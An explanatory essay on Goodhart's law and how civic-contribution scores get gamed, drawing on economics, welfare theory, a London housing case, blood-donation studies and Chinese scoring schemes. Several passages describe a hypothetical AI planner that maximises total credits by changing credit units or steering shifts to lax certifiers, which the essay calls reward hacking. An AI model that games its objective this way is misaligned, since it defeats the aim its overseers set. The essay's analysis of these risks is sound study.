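# Goodhart's law and the gaming of civic-contribution scores that an AI system maximises

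## What a civic-contribution score is and why measures fail as targets

A civic-contribution score is a running total of credits that a resident collects for acts useful to the community, such as volunteering or giving blood. The total affects what the resident gets, such as a place in a housing queue, a school place, a discount or money. The score is a proxy, a quantity that officials measure in place of something they can't measure directly. The welfare aim, which is what they care about, is that people's lives go well. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy tends to become a worse measure of its aim once people treat it as a target. Residents who want a flat will try to raise their totals, and officials whose bosses look at those totals will try to raise them too. An AI system instructed to maximise credits will do the same,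 and it can try far more options than a person can.

The designer of a score must decide which acts count, how many credits each act earns, who records the acts, and what the credits buy. Acts left off the list earn no credits. The credit values are exchange rates between acts, such as how many hours of litter picking equal one blood donation, and no market exists to set them. The official, agency or volunteer who enters or certifies the credits often has an interest in the result. What the credits buy determines how much a resident gains or loses with each one.

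### An example town, and two real proposals

Suppose a town has 50,000 adults and a yearly fund of 10 million, which the council shares out in proportion to credits. Residents earn one credit for each volunteer hour they log. If 5,000 residents log an average of 100 hours each, they earn 500,000 credits in total. Each credit is then worth 20, and the average volunteer receives 2,000 a year. The other 45,000 adults get nothing from the fund. Many residents also care for their neighbours by fetching shopping, minding children or sitting with somebody's father. Suppose this care comes to 1 million hours a year, twice the logged total. Nobody logs it, so the council has no record of it and doesn't pay for it.

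A volunteer who invents 100 hours gains almost exactly 2,000. The other volunteers lose about 0.40 each, which is too little for anyone to complain about. Residents can also collect more credits honestly. If they move 100,000 hours from helping neighbours to logged shifts, credits rise by a fifth while the town still gets 1.5 million hours of help. The town may be better or worse off, depending on which hours did more good, and the council can't tell that from the credits. Gaming means raising the measured quantity in ways that don't serve the aim, whether or not anybody breaks a rule. So if the neighbours needed the help more, moving those hours is gaming, just as inventing hours is.

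Some Chinese cities and villages already score their residents, and people continue to propose more ambitious versions. *Life-Credit Cards*, a proposal on the web forum LessWrong, describes a society after money in which a card balance reflects a person's health, learning, work, caregiving and community life. People spend the credits on scarce goods such as well-placed housing. Merchants accept them because a merchant with more credits moves up a tier and gets priority for materials or energy. Everyone would be guaranteed food, shelter and essential healthcare whatever their score. The proposal includes a warning about "credit farming" (fake activities, low-quality participation and rings of people who vouch for one another). It is weak evidence of serious interest, because the forum automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written by language models and the post is labelled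 a "thought experiment".

*Bit-politeia* (Yang, 2026) sets out a more detailed mechanism for rewarding scientific research. Each member acts only through an AI agent, and the agents sit in groups of 3 to 25, arranged in up to ten levels. When one agent proposes a reward for a piece of research, the others in its group judge the work and suggest an amount. The higher levels collect the suggestions, and the top group confirms a payment in virtual currency. Yang cites Goodhart's law as a reason for the design, arguing that any fixed metric invites gaming, so the criteria have to keep adapting. He also thinks the mechanism could extend to resource allocation at every level of society. But he concedes that a member could collect rewards for fabricated findings, since other researchers would discover the fraud only when they tried to repeat the work. To address this, he proposes heavy penalties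 and freezing the reward until the results of repeat experiments are in. Yang reports no trial of the design.

### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern claimed

Goodhart's law began as a joke about monetary policy. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that around 1970 he and his colleagues at the Bank of England estimated how much money people would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The equation fitted well, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending, because if the demand for money was that predictable, the Bank could control the money supply with interest rates alone. The limits were removed in 1971, and in 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the equation predicted.

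Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart's explanation is that the banks, now free to compete, bid so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back. Meanwhile, the equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, kept working. The relationships also became unreliable in most developed countries, and the one for the central bank's preferred indicator almost always broke down worst. The oil shock and the property boom could explain why every equation got worse, but not why the chosen ones failed most.

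Goodhart turned this into a quip for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. In a bibliography of its research, the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies his paper "Problems of Monetary Management" as the first reference to the law. The usual wording is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes", though he drops "tend to" in *Whither Now?*. In a first-person account reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the remark as a "throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

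Donald Campbell, a founder of programme evaluation, made a similar point about social statistics. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in the reference entry *Campbell's Law*). His examples include police forces whose superiors judge them by the share of crimes solved. Officers fail to record complaints, or delay recording them until they have solved the case, and they press suspects to confess to crimes they didn't commit. Campbell (1976) notes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that he presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, more than a year before the Sydney conference. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, therefore think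 Campbell arguably has priority.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote, in a 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

These three claims, which people treat as one law, differ in ways that matter to a designer. Goodhart's claim is about prediction. A statistical relationship stops holding once somebody uses it for control, even if nobody is dishonest (the banks were competing, as the Bank had wanted). Campbell's claim is that the activity itself is damaged as well as the number. A detective who extracts a false confession distorts the statistic and also puts an innocent person in prison. Campbell also treats the harm as a matter of degree, so the less a council uses an indicator, the less trouble it should expect. Strathern's wording, read literally, condemns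 every target regardless of how much it is used, which is more than Goodhart's evidence or Campbell's examples can support. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is enormous. Campbell's claim is probably the most useful of the three for somebody deciding how much money to attach to a credit.

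### Four ways for credits and welfare to come apart

None of these statements includes a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant, building on an earlier essay by Garrabrant, distinguish four mechanisms. They write *G* for the true goal and *M* for the measure, and imagine a regulator who can see only *M* and keeps whatever scores above a threshold.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If *M* is *G* plus a random error, then choosing a high *M* means choosing people with a high *G* and also people with a lucky error. In the example town, suppose that the real contributions of volunteers average 100 hours with a standard deviation of 20, and that careless logging adds an error, zero on average, with the same spread. With normal distributions and equal variances, half of any lead over the average is error. So the best guess for a volunteer with 160 credits is

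100 + ½ × (160 − 100) = 130 real hours.

The council pays her for 160 and has overestimated what it is getting. She is still a reasonable choice, since 130 is well above average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this kind of overestimate as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

Extremal failure happens when the search for a high score leads outside the range in which anyone has checked how the score relates to the help it is meant to measure. Before the scheme, few volunteers in the town gave more than 200 hours a year, and within that range more hours meant more help. Now a resident logs 3,000 hours, over eight hours a day with no day off, and collects nearly 60,000 credits. Her food bank may already have had more helpers than parcels. In that case, the council wrongly assumed that every extra hour adds the same amount of help, an error Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Alternatively,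 hardly anyone may be able to work 3,000 hours, and claims of this size may come mostly from people who sign in at two places at once. The process that generates the credits has then changed, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime, and even an accurate model of ordinary volunteers would not show how much help these claims represent.

Causal failure results from the regulator's own actions. Suppose the council notices less loneliness on streets with many logged hours. People on those streets know one another, which makes them more likely both to volunteer and to drop in for tea. The council then opens litter-picking shifts on the lonelier streets. Hours go up but loneliness doesn't change, because the shifts add hours without helping neighbours get to know one another. In the crudest case, the council sets the measure directly. If it grants a credit for every half hour instead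 of every hour, the town's total doubles to 1 million and each credit is worth 10 instead of 20, though nobody has done anything differently.

Adversarial failure requires somebody else with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish people who exploit the regulator's reliance on the measure to get something they already wanted from people whose motive was created by the regulator's reward. A club that wanted members before there were any credits might register its social evenings as volunteering because the council gives free rooms to clubs with many hours. Two residents who sign off each other's imaginary shifts for the money, however, would have had no reason to do so without the fund. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second pattern a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people started to breed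 them.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's essay, includes the objections that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection seems historically correct, since random error plays no part in the Bank of England story, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories don't match the original statements. The distinctions are still useful because the failures need different remedies. Better record-keeping, for example, reduces regressional error but does nothing about litter picking on lonely streets.

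### Competition, and who can push the score up

The town's fund is fixed, so residents compete for it even if they don't mean to. Suppose volunteers start padding their logs by half. Credits rise to 750,000, and each is now worth 13.33. A typical padder claims 150 hours and receives 2,000, the same as when everyone was honest. A volunteer who still logs a truthful 100 hours receives 1,333, a third less than before. Padding therefore gains volunteers nothing except avoiding the loss that other people's padding would cause them.

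Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, builds a general model of contests judged by a proxy for the real goal, such as publication counts in science, test scores in schools and patient numbers in medicine. The model treats the proxy and the goal as two directions separated by a "goal angle". The cosine of this angle, which Braganza defines as the information in the proxy, is the amount of good done by each unit of effort aimed only at the proxy. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so a unit of effort achieves half a unit of the goal. At 90 degrees it achieves nothing, and at 120 degrees it does half a unit of harm.

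The simulation then runs in rounds. In each round, competitors look at their rank on the proxy and adjust their effort. Some of those near the bottom drop out, and newcomers replace them, copying the winners' practices with small variations. In the example town, the competitors might be volunteer clubs. A club that logs too modestly loses its members and closes, and the next club to open copies the ones that log generously. Practices can therefore drift towards the proxy without anyone deciding to cheat.

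In Braganza's model, corruption settles at a level that depends on how much information the proxy carries and how strongly people want to do the job well for its own sake. It doesn't become total, despite his title. The result comes from simulated agents, and Braganza grants that much of the evidence from real institutions is qualitative, drawn from interviews, editorials and surveys, partly because the neglected parts of a goal tend to be hard to count. Still, the proxy's information and people's motivation are the right things to ask about in any actual scheme.

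Residents can raise the credits, as can the people who compete for the fund. Residents control how they spend their time and what they claim for it, so they can volunteer more, move hours from unlogged care to logged shifts, or make false claims.

Recorders control what enters the ledger. In the town they are mostly club secretaries and a few council staff, and if the council praises or funds them according to the hours they certify, a strict recorder works against her own interests. She can inflate the score without writing down any false entries, by not asking questions. Goodhart later described a similar incentive in *Goodhart's law*, where he points out that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may hold back when they notice that the people they regulate are manipulating the result.

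The AI planner is an AI system that sets the scheme's rules or allocates its resources to maximise an objective that somebody has written down. In the town, it could choose which activities qualify, how many credits each one earns, which shifts to open and which clubs may certify hours. If its objective is total credits, the half-hour credit is about the easiest plan. A designer would spot and forbid that plan, but she might miss one that moves shifts, a few at a time, to the clubs whose secretaries approve the most claims. Residents and secretaries would behave no worse than before, and the planner would need no concept of fraud, only data on which clubs yield the most credits per shift. AI systems have found similar ways to get a high score in other settings, a behaviour that researchers call reward hacking. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter more when more power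 goes into optimising the proxy, which they think makes the problem especially critical for AI.

Controls on one party don't constrain the others. Spot checks on volunteers won't reveal that the planner has set an unreasonable exchange rate between blood donation and litter picking, and switching the planner off wouldn't make the club secretaries stricter.

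## Stating the welfare aim and choosing what earns credits

A council has to say what the score should improve, and for whom, before it decides how many credits a litter-picking shift is worth. The example town shares its fund among adults, so a child gains only through a parent who volunteers, and people in the next town don't count. That may be reasonable, since the money belongs to the town, but it affects what the council will call a success. If credits for giving blood attract donors who would otherwise have given in the next town, the local total rises but the region has no more blood than before.

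The council also has to decide how to combine the welfare of different people, because almost any way of sharing a fund leaves somebody worse off than another way would. It has to give an AI planner a formula for this, whereas a committee could stay vague and settle each case as it comes.

### Four ways to add up welfare

A resident's utility, *u*, is a number for how well her life goes. The utilitarian sum adds up everybody's *u*. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) points out that maximising this sum also maximises average utility. Under this rule, a housebound resident who can't volunteer has the same claim as anyone else, and she gets more of the fund if she would benefit more from it.

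Usually she would, since money tends to do more good for people who have little. But Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, notes that this empirical generalisation has exceptions. If her illness means that money can't help her much, giving it to the volunteer produces the larger sum. Parfit describes an alternative, the Priority View, on which "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". A small benefit to the housebound resident can then outweigh a larger one to the volunteer. Her claim depends on how badly off she is in absolute terms, and would be just as strong if nobody were better off. It also doesn't depend on where she lives, so a council that accepts the view needs a separate reason to exclude people outside the town. Parfit doesn't say how much extra weight the worse off should get, and thinks we can only use our judgement. Economists usually write the view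 as a sum of *g*(*u*), where *u* is a person's welfare and *g* rises more and more slowly as *u* grows. Somebody has to choose *g*, which determines how much extra weight the worse off get.

The maximin rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, ranks arrangements only by the utility of the worst-off person. It permits unequal rewards only if they leave that person at least as well off as any other arrangement would. If that person can't contribute, the credits have to help her by encouraging other people to do things that benefit her.

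The Nash product, an idea from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), which covers methods for letting residents share out a municipal budget, describes it as a compromise between total utility and the utility of the worst-off person. *Nash Welfare Guarantees for Fair and Efficient Coverage* (2022) lists "scale freeness" among its properties, which means that measuring one person's utility in different units doesn't change which allocation comes out best. That is attractive to a council with no common unit for measuring residents' happiness. However, if one person has a utility of zero, the whole product is zero, even if everyone else is doing well. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024)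 avoids this by scaling utilities up to a minimum of 1. A council that did the same would be deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much priority to give destitute people.

### What a 90 to 10 split costs

Suppose a fund of 100 has two claimants, an active volunteer and a housebound resident, and the credits divide it 90 to 10. Both live on the fund alone, and each person's utility is the natural logarithm of what she receives. With this utility an extra unit of money does nine times as much good for the person who has 10 as for the person who has 90. The sum of utilities is

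ln 90 + ln 10 = 4.50 + 2.30 = 6.80,

while an equal split gives 2 × ln 50 = 7.82.

The volunteer's supporters can reply that the fund would be smaller without the credits, because people would do less. If the proportions stay at 90 to 10, a fund of size *F* matches the equal split of a fund of 100 when 0.9*F* × 0.1*F* = 50 × 50, which gives *F* ≈ 167. The credits would have to increase the fund by two thirds to break even under this rule, and by a different amount under other rules.

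| Rule | 90/10 split | 50/50 split | Fund at which 90/10 breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of money | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of log utilities | 6.80 | 7.82 | 167 |
| Nash product of the two shares | 900 | 2,500 | 167 |
| Priority View, with *g* the square root of log utility | 3.64 | 3.96 | 180 |
| Maximin (the smaller share) | 10 | 50 | 500 |

The Nash product ranks allocations the same way as the sum of the log utilities, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product. *Budget-feasible Maximum Nash Social Welfare Allocation is Almost Envy-free* (2020) places the average, the Nash product and the minimum in one family of "generalised means", where one parameter controls how much low values count. For shares of 90 and 10, the average is 50, the geometric mean (the square root of the Nash product) is 30 and the minimum is 10. An equal split scores 50 on all three, so for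 the 90/10 split to match it, the fund would have to grow by a factor of 50/50, 50/30 or 50/10.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that neither person has anything else. If each also has 50 from another source, the break-even fund under log utility falls from 167 to about 123. A score used to allocate theatre tickets therefore needs much less justification than one that determines who can pay the rent. In the example town the fund can't grow, so any gain would have to come from extra help that residents give one another. The council would have to find out whether that help exists.

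### Contribution, need or a lottery

None of these rules takes account of what people have earned. Parfit explicitly assumes that nobody in his examples deserves to be better off or has a prior entitlement to the goods. Showing that 7.82 is greater than 6.80 therefore won't persuade someone who believes that volunteers deserve more. The council should say whether credits are an incentive or a reward for merit. If they are an incentive, they are wasted on a resident who would have volunteered anyway. If they are a reward for merit, that resident should receive them, but it is then hard to explain why the housebound resident, who would volunteer if she could, deserves less.

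*Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) draws on the political theorist Jon Elster's work on how institutions allocate particular scarce goods. Some institutions prioritise the people who are worst off beforehand, as most American homelessness services do. Elite public schools may choose the pupils who will do best afterwards, even if the school adds little. In an emergency, doctors often treat the patients who will benefit most. Other institutions use queues, quotas or lotteries.

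Suppose the town has one empty flat and three applicants, whose welfare the council can somehow measure from 0 to 10. The flat would raise the housebound resident from 2 to 4, the overcrowded family from 4 to 8 and the volunteer from 7 to 9. The council would choose the housebound resident if it went by need, the family if it went by the greatest gain (which here also gives the largest utilitarian sum), and the volunteer if it went by the highest final welfare or by credits. A lottery would give each a one-in-three chance, which Parfit mentions as a fair procedure when a good can't be divided. The council can't choose among these grounds by arithmetic, and Das thinks that none of the three welfare-based ones is best in every setting.

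The London borough of Southwark combined several of them in a housing scheme that reached the High Court. *XC, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Southwark* (Garnham, 2017) describes how officials put each applicant in one of four bands, largely according to need. Within a band, they ranked people by "priority stars" and then by registration date. Some stars were for recognised housing needs. A household earned another if an adult had worked at least 16 hours a week for nine of the past 12 months, and an applicant could earn one by volunteering for a charity or other non-profit body for at least 10 hours a month over six months.

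XC, as the court called her, was a disabled woman who said she could neither work nor volunteer. She said she also cared for her adult son, who lived elsewhere in the borough and might phone her 15 to 20 times a day for help. This care was not for a charity, so it earned no star. The council replied that volunteering would take her only about two and a half hours a week. Garnham found it "perfectly plain" that the stars indirectly discriminated against women and disabled people, in a passage quoted in Cornerstone Barristers' notes on the case.

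He nevertheless upheld the scheme. Goudie (2017) explains in *Allocation scheme* that the question was whether the discrimination was a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, which included encouraging residents to contribute to the community. Baker, the council's barrister, writes in *Housing allocations and prioritising working households* that the court accepted that Southwark had used the least intrusive measure possible. In *R (H) v Ealing LBC*, Etherton describes how Ealing, another London council, set aside some lettings for "working households" and "model tenants" and also had to answer claims of discrimination in court.

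The Southwark ruling settles whether a council may do this, but not whether the stars persuaded anyone to volunteer. The stars may also have mattered little to XC, since the council had told her that it would not rehouse people in her band through the bidding system. Her case is more useful for showing how the scheme classified care. The scheme recognised a "need to give or receive care" as a welfare ground for moving but did not count care as a contribution, presumably because a charity can confirm a volunteer's hours, whereas a son on the phone can't confirm a carer's.

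### Paying for the act that is easy to see

People may do less of an act if it earns no credits while other acts do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard economic model of this. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

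In the model, a person divides her effort among several tasks, and the burden on her depends only on the total. She does some work without being paid for it, because work is pleasant up to a point, and within that amount she doesn't mind which task she does. If somebody asks her to divide her time sensibly, she will. But once one task pays and another doesn't, every hour on the unpaid task costs her an hour's pay, so she moves all her effort to the paid one. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the measured task is valuable and the worker doesn't mind risk.

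Take a resident of the town with 10 hours to give. She spends *v* hours on logged volunteering and *c* hours on unlogged care for neighbours, and the welfare she produces is

*W* = 2√*v* + 2√*c*.

Because of the square roots, each extra hour of either kind does less good than the one before. The best division is 5 and 5, where *W* = 4√5 = 8.94. If the council gives credits for *v* alone and she follows the credits, she chooses 10 and 0, and *W* = 2√10 = 6.32. Her score doubles, but welfare falls by 29%. An AI planner whose objective was total credits would rate this as the best result available.

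The usual defence of such a payment is that it makes people do more in total. To get back to 8.94 in this example, she would have to volunteer for 20 hours, twice the total time she previously spent on both activities.

The least realistic part of the calculation is the complete switch, since few people would abandon a sick neighbour to earn credits for litter picking. If our resident keeps just 2 hours for care, *W* is 8.49, a loss of about 5%, so most of the damage comes from losing those last 2 hours. The council therefore needs to know how much care each logged hour displaces.

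Holmstrom and Milgrom give a more general formula that uses exactly this quantity. If the logged hours are accurate, it reduces to

best payment per logged hour = value of that hour − (hours of care displaced × value of an hour of care).

Suppose an hour of volunteering is worth 20 to the town, which is what a credit now pays, and an hour of care is worth 30. If each logged hour of volunteering displaces half an hour of care, the council should pay 20 − 15 = 5. If it displaces a full hour, the payment should be 20 − 30 = −10, meaning the council should discourage volunteering. If volunteers meet lonely neighbours on their shifts and then help them more, displacement is negative and the payment should be above 20. Errors in the record also lower the appropriate payment when residents dislike an uncertain income.

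The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from businesses. Fast-food franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, keep at least 90% of each extra sale, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. In the electronic components industry, the difficulty of measuring each person's sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives on commission. Both patterns fit the theory, but they are correlations among firms, and neither involves people shifting their time from helping neighbours to picking litter.

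Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another. A council can't assign residents to jobs, but it can give credits for acts that hardly compete with care. Giving blood takes little time, so a credit for it should displace less care than a credit for a weekly shift.

### Why not measure more things?

A natural response is to log care as well. In the town, this would add a million hours to the 500,000 already recorded. The value of each credit would fall from 20 to 6.67, and the average volunteer's yearly payment would fall from 2,000 to 667. Carers would finally receive something, but volunteers would probably object.

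Somebody would have to verify the claims. If a typical visit lasts two hours, there are 500,000 visits a year, most of them in private homes. Usually the only witness is the person receiving the care, who depends on the carer and would find it awkward to refuse to sign. Phone records or location data could confirm some visits, but the council would then have a record of who visits whom and for how long. For XC, it would have to log her son's calls. An official could reasonably decide that this intrusion would reduce welfare more than the credits would increase it.

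Logging care doesn't fix the division of effort either, unless the council also sets the right credit rates. Suppose care earns 1.1 credits an hour and volunteering earns 1. A resident who follows the credits now spends all 10 hours on care, and *W* is back at 6.32, since the formula treats the two activities alike. At equal rates, she has no reason to prefer either activity, so she may not choose 5 hours of each. To steer her to that split, the council would have to make the credits for each activity shrink with every extra hour, just as the benefits do. That would require knowing the true value of each hour, and the council adopted the score because it didn't know this.

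How many credits litter picking should earn relative to giving blood is also a political question, because data can't settle it if residents disagree about what a clean park is worth. Das describes two ways of getting such weights from the public. In work on kidney exchange, Freedman and colleagues asked people which features of a patient should count and estimated weights from the answers. Lee and colleagues had the people affected build computer models of their own views, which then voted. Either method would at least make clear whose opinions the weights reflect, but Das warns that it could also reproduce those people's prejudices. In the 1960s a committee in Seattle decided which patients would get kidney dialysis, relying heavily on a judgement of "social worth" that tended to favour economic status. A town that voted on credit values could similarly disadvantage people who are rarely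 seen at public events.

### Does payment spoil the motive?

People may also do less of a good deed, or stop doing it, once somebody pays them for it. Economists call this motivation crowding out. One explanation, which *Blood donor incentives* takes from the psychological and economic literature, is that people help partly so that others will think well of them, and a reward makes it harder to tell generosity from self-interest.

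*When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* reviews a survey in which about 50% of people agreed to accept a nuclear waste repository nearby, but only about 25% agreed when the question included compensation. It also reviews daycare centres that introduced a fine for collecting children late. Parents were then late more often, and this continued after the centres dropped the fine. The survey recorded only what people said they would accept. The daycare result records what parents did, but in response to a penalty, whereas a council's credits are a reward.

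Blood donation is a better test, because researchers have offered donors real rewards. It is also the subject of the best-known argument against payment, Richard Titmuss's book *The Gift Relationship*. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, point out that Titmuss objected to payment on moral grounds and predicted worse blood and more waste, rather than the fall in quantity that people often attribute to him. Their review found seven randomised studies with 93,328 participants, and they could pool five of them. The odds of donating were 22% higher with an incentive, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 9% lower to 63% higher. They conclude that incentives had no impact, but an interval that wide is also compatible with a useful increase, though it makes a large crowding-out effect unlikely.

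Macis, an economist, reads the evidence more favourably in a World Bank blog post about a 2013 review that he wrote with Nicola Lacetera and Robert Slonim. Of 19 rewards tested in the field, 18 increased donations, and larger rewards worked better. The exception was a free cholesterol test, although health checks had been among the most popular rewards in surveys. The 15 rewards with safety data showed no harm, according to a passage from the review quoted in Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?* Niza and colleagues pooled only published randomised trials, while Macis and his co-authors also included observational studies. They counted how many rewards had a positive effect, which gives a small success the same weight as a large one, and some of the experiments they reviewed were their own.

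Individual studies mostly support Macis. Goette and Stutzer, in *Blood Donations and Incentives*, followed more than 10,000 previous donors for three months and found that lottery tickets increased donations, especially among the less motivated, with no drop afterwards. Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues (2012), in *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, found that only the higher-valued rewards worked in Argentina. *A Model for Rapid Innovation* reports a more recent American trial of payment for research samples, in which 1.31% of people offered $100 gave blood, compared with 0.35% of those offered $25. That is a 274% increase, but it amounts to about ten people compared with three.

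In *Rewarding Volunteers*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2014) worked with the American Red Cross to offer blood donors gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15. More people gave blood, but some had only changed where or when they gave. A related paper on nearly 14,000 blood drives found that a substantial proportion of the extra donations came from people who left neighbouring drives that offered no reward, according to the abstract reproduced in Blattman's *Markets in bloody everything*. A town that counted only its own donors would mistake people drawn from neighbouring towns for new donors and overstate its success.

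So a council has little reason to fear that a modest reward will put blood donors off. It should be more cautious about applying that result to care work. Clinic staff can see who turns up and can test the blood, while nobody makes similar checks on an afternoon spent with a lonely neighbour. Macis also notes that the rewards were typically for attending, which gives an ineligible donor less reason to lie about her health. These studies counted how often people gave, and a patient who receives a pint of blood benefits equally whatever the donor's motive, but the neighbour may care a great deal whether her visitor came for the credits.

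A council can still support care without counting the hours. XC received a carer's allowance, which goes to a person for being a carer and doesn't rise with each phone call she answers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, it is close to a fixed wage. It gives her no reason to prefer one kind of help to another or to prolong a visit so that more time is recorded, and the council needs to know only that she is looking after someone.

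## What happened in Chinese cities and villages that score residents

Local governments in China have been scoring residents since the early 2010s, so their schemes offer evidence about how people respond to a civic-contribution score. China has no single national score for each citizen, though many people outside the country imagine that it does. Fowler, Dicker and Zhang, for example, call the social credit system "a national scoring system" in *China's new social credit rules just dropped*.

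### Local scores and national blacklists

MERICS, a German research institute, reports in *China's Social Credit System in 2021* that an all-encompassing score was never part of the plan. The national system consists mainly of files and blacklists that record whether companies and people obey the law. According to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, at least ten million people are on a blacklist, and some of them can't travel by plane or high-speed train.

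Scoring systems for individuals are local. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises a study by sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, which found that 19 of about 330 cities ran systems combining rewards and punishments for residents' behaviour. In *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, Chen and Grossklags (2025) counted 56 personal scoring systems in early 2024, 55 in cities and one covering Hainan province. Their count includes Hangzhou's system, which has over five million registered users, and schemes with no clear scoring method.

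The central government has also cut back the penalties. In 2019 China's economic planning body told local governments that they could use points to reward people but not to punish them. Many still used social credit to enforce pandemic rules. At the end of 2020 the central government limited blacklisting to severe violations of the law and threatened to abolish pilots that didn't comply. Most of the experiments then ended or faded away, according to The China Story. Rongcheng, a small city in Shandong province known for compulsory scoring, made its scheme voluntary and reduced the range of behaviour it covered. German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody cared about collecting points any more.

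In 2025 and 2026 the government has focused its social credit work on companies. Since April 2026, firms have been able to apply to clear negative entries from their records, according to CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*. In March 2026 the State Council's General Office published its *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*. China's social credit law was still not in force on 17 January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. The government's plan for 2024 and 2025 also included more work on points for citizens, and thousands of villages still run points schemes with small rewards.

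None of the national plans settled what social credit was for. The China Story recounts that when researchers asked local officials in 2019 what the system was, the officials asked the researchers if they could explain it. A city can't check whether its score tracks an aim that nobody has stated.

### The rules in Meritown

Liu and Rona-Tas use the name "Meritown" for a city of a million people in north-east China with a reputation as a national model. Under its 2019 regulation, every adult starts with 1,000 points, which puts them at level A on an eight-level scale from AAA to D. Of the 389 rules for changing the total, 124 reward good behaviour and 265 punish bad behaviour. Residents rated AAA get perks such as a discount on heating bills, while those rated D face police monitoring. Residents can appeal online.

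About two thirds of the offences that affect scores were already illegal or against existing regulations. The rest gave local officials authority over matters the law didn't cover. Two thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal but unwelcome to officials. A resident who petitions about a blocked sewer gives the city information about her welfare. If she keeps quiet to protect her score, the city's records look better but the sewer is still blocked.

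Ordinary residents of Meritown earn 2 points for every 10 hours of volunteering. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions also says that 300 hours earns 50 points, and notes that this cancels the 50 points a resident loses for abusing a family member. The two figures are inconsistent, since 300 hours at the ordinary rate would earn 60 points. Meritown may have a cap or a separate award for reaching 300 hours, but the Center's summary doesn't include an explanation. At the ordinary rate, an abuser could regain the 50 points with 250 hours of volunteering, or about five hours a week for a year.

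The same rate gives a price in volunteer hours for other items on the list.

| Event in Meritown | Points | Equivalent in volunteer hours |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with disease control in the pandemic | +100 | 500 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 | 250 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 | 250 |
| Working as a private tutor while teaching in a public school | −20 | 100 |
| Not wearing a mask in the pandemic | −10 | 50 |

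It is hard to justify deducting as many points for a failed business as for violence at home. But better exchange rates wouldn't solve the underlying problem, which comes from adding everything together. A total of 1,000 can belong to a resident who has done nothing or to one who abused a relative and then spent 250 hours picking up litter. Anyone who sees only the total, including an AI planner, can't tell them apart.

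A city can avoid this by scoring different kinds of conduct separately, so that volunteering never offsets harm to a relative. Meritown partly did this by listing 71 severe offences that immediately lower a resident's rating, whatever their total, so a conviction for drunk driving takes someone from AAA to B. The abuse example suggests, though, that officials were not applying this rule to every act that most people would consider severe.

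The city also changed the rules to suit its priorities. Meritown added more rewards for volunteering during a civic engagement campaign, and quickly added the items on masks and disease control during the pandemic. A resident's total could therefore rise from one year to the next without any change in her behaviour, because the city had changed the list, much as half-hour credits would double the total in the example town.

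The rewards were modest for most residents, but public servants had more to lose. They had to earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and from 2020 they could earn those points only by volunteering. Their rules were also more detailed, with deductions for playing cards at work or showing a bad attitude to clients.

### Who writes the points down

Yang Qiuyun was one of ten "information gatherers" in a village in Rongcheng. In *The complex reality of China's social credit system*, Gan describes her walking around every day with a pen and paper, and a house so full of files that some were stacked on her bed. She recorded 2 points for a man who spent eight hours putting up a basketball hoop, 30 for one who donated a television worth 3,000 yuan, and 10 each for two villagers with a son in the army in Tibet. High scorers received more rice, cooking oil and cash.

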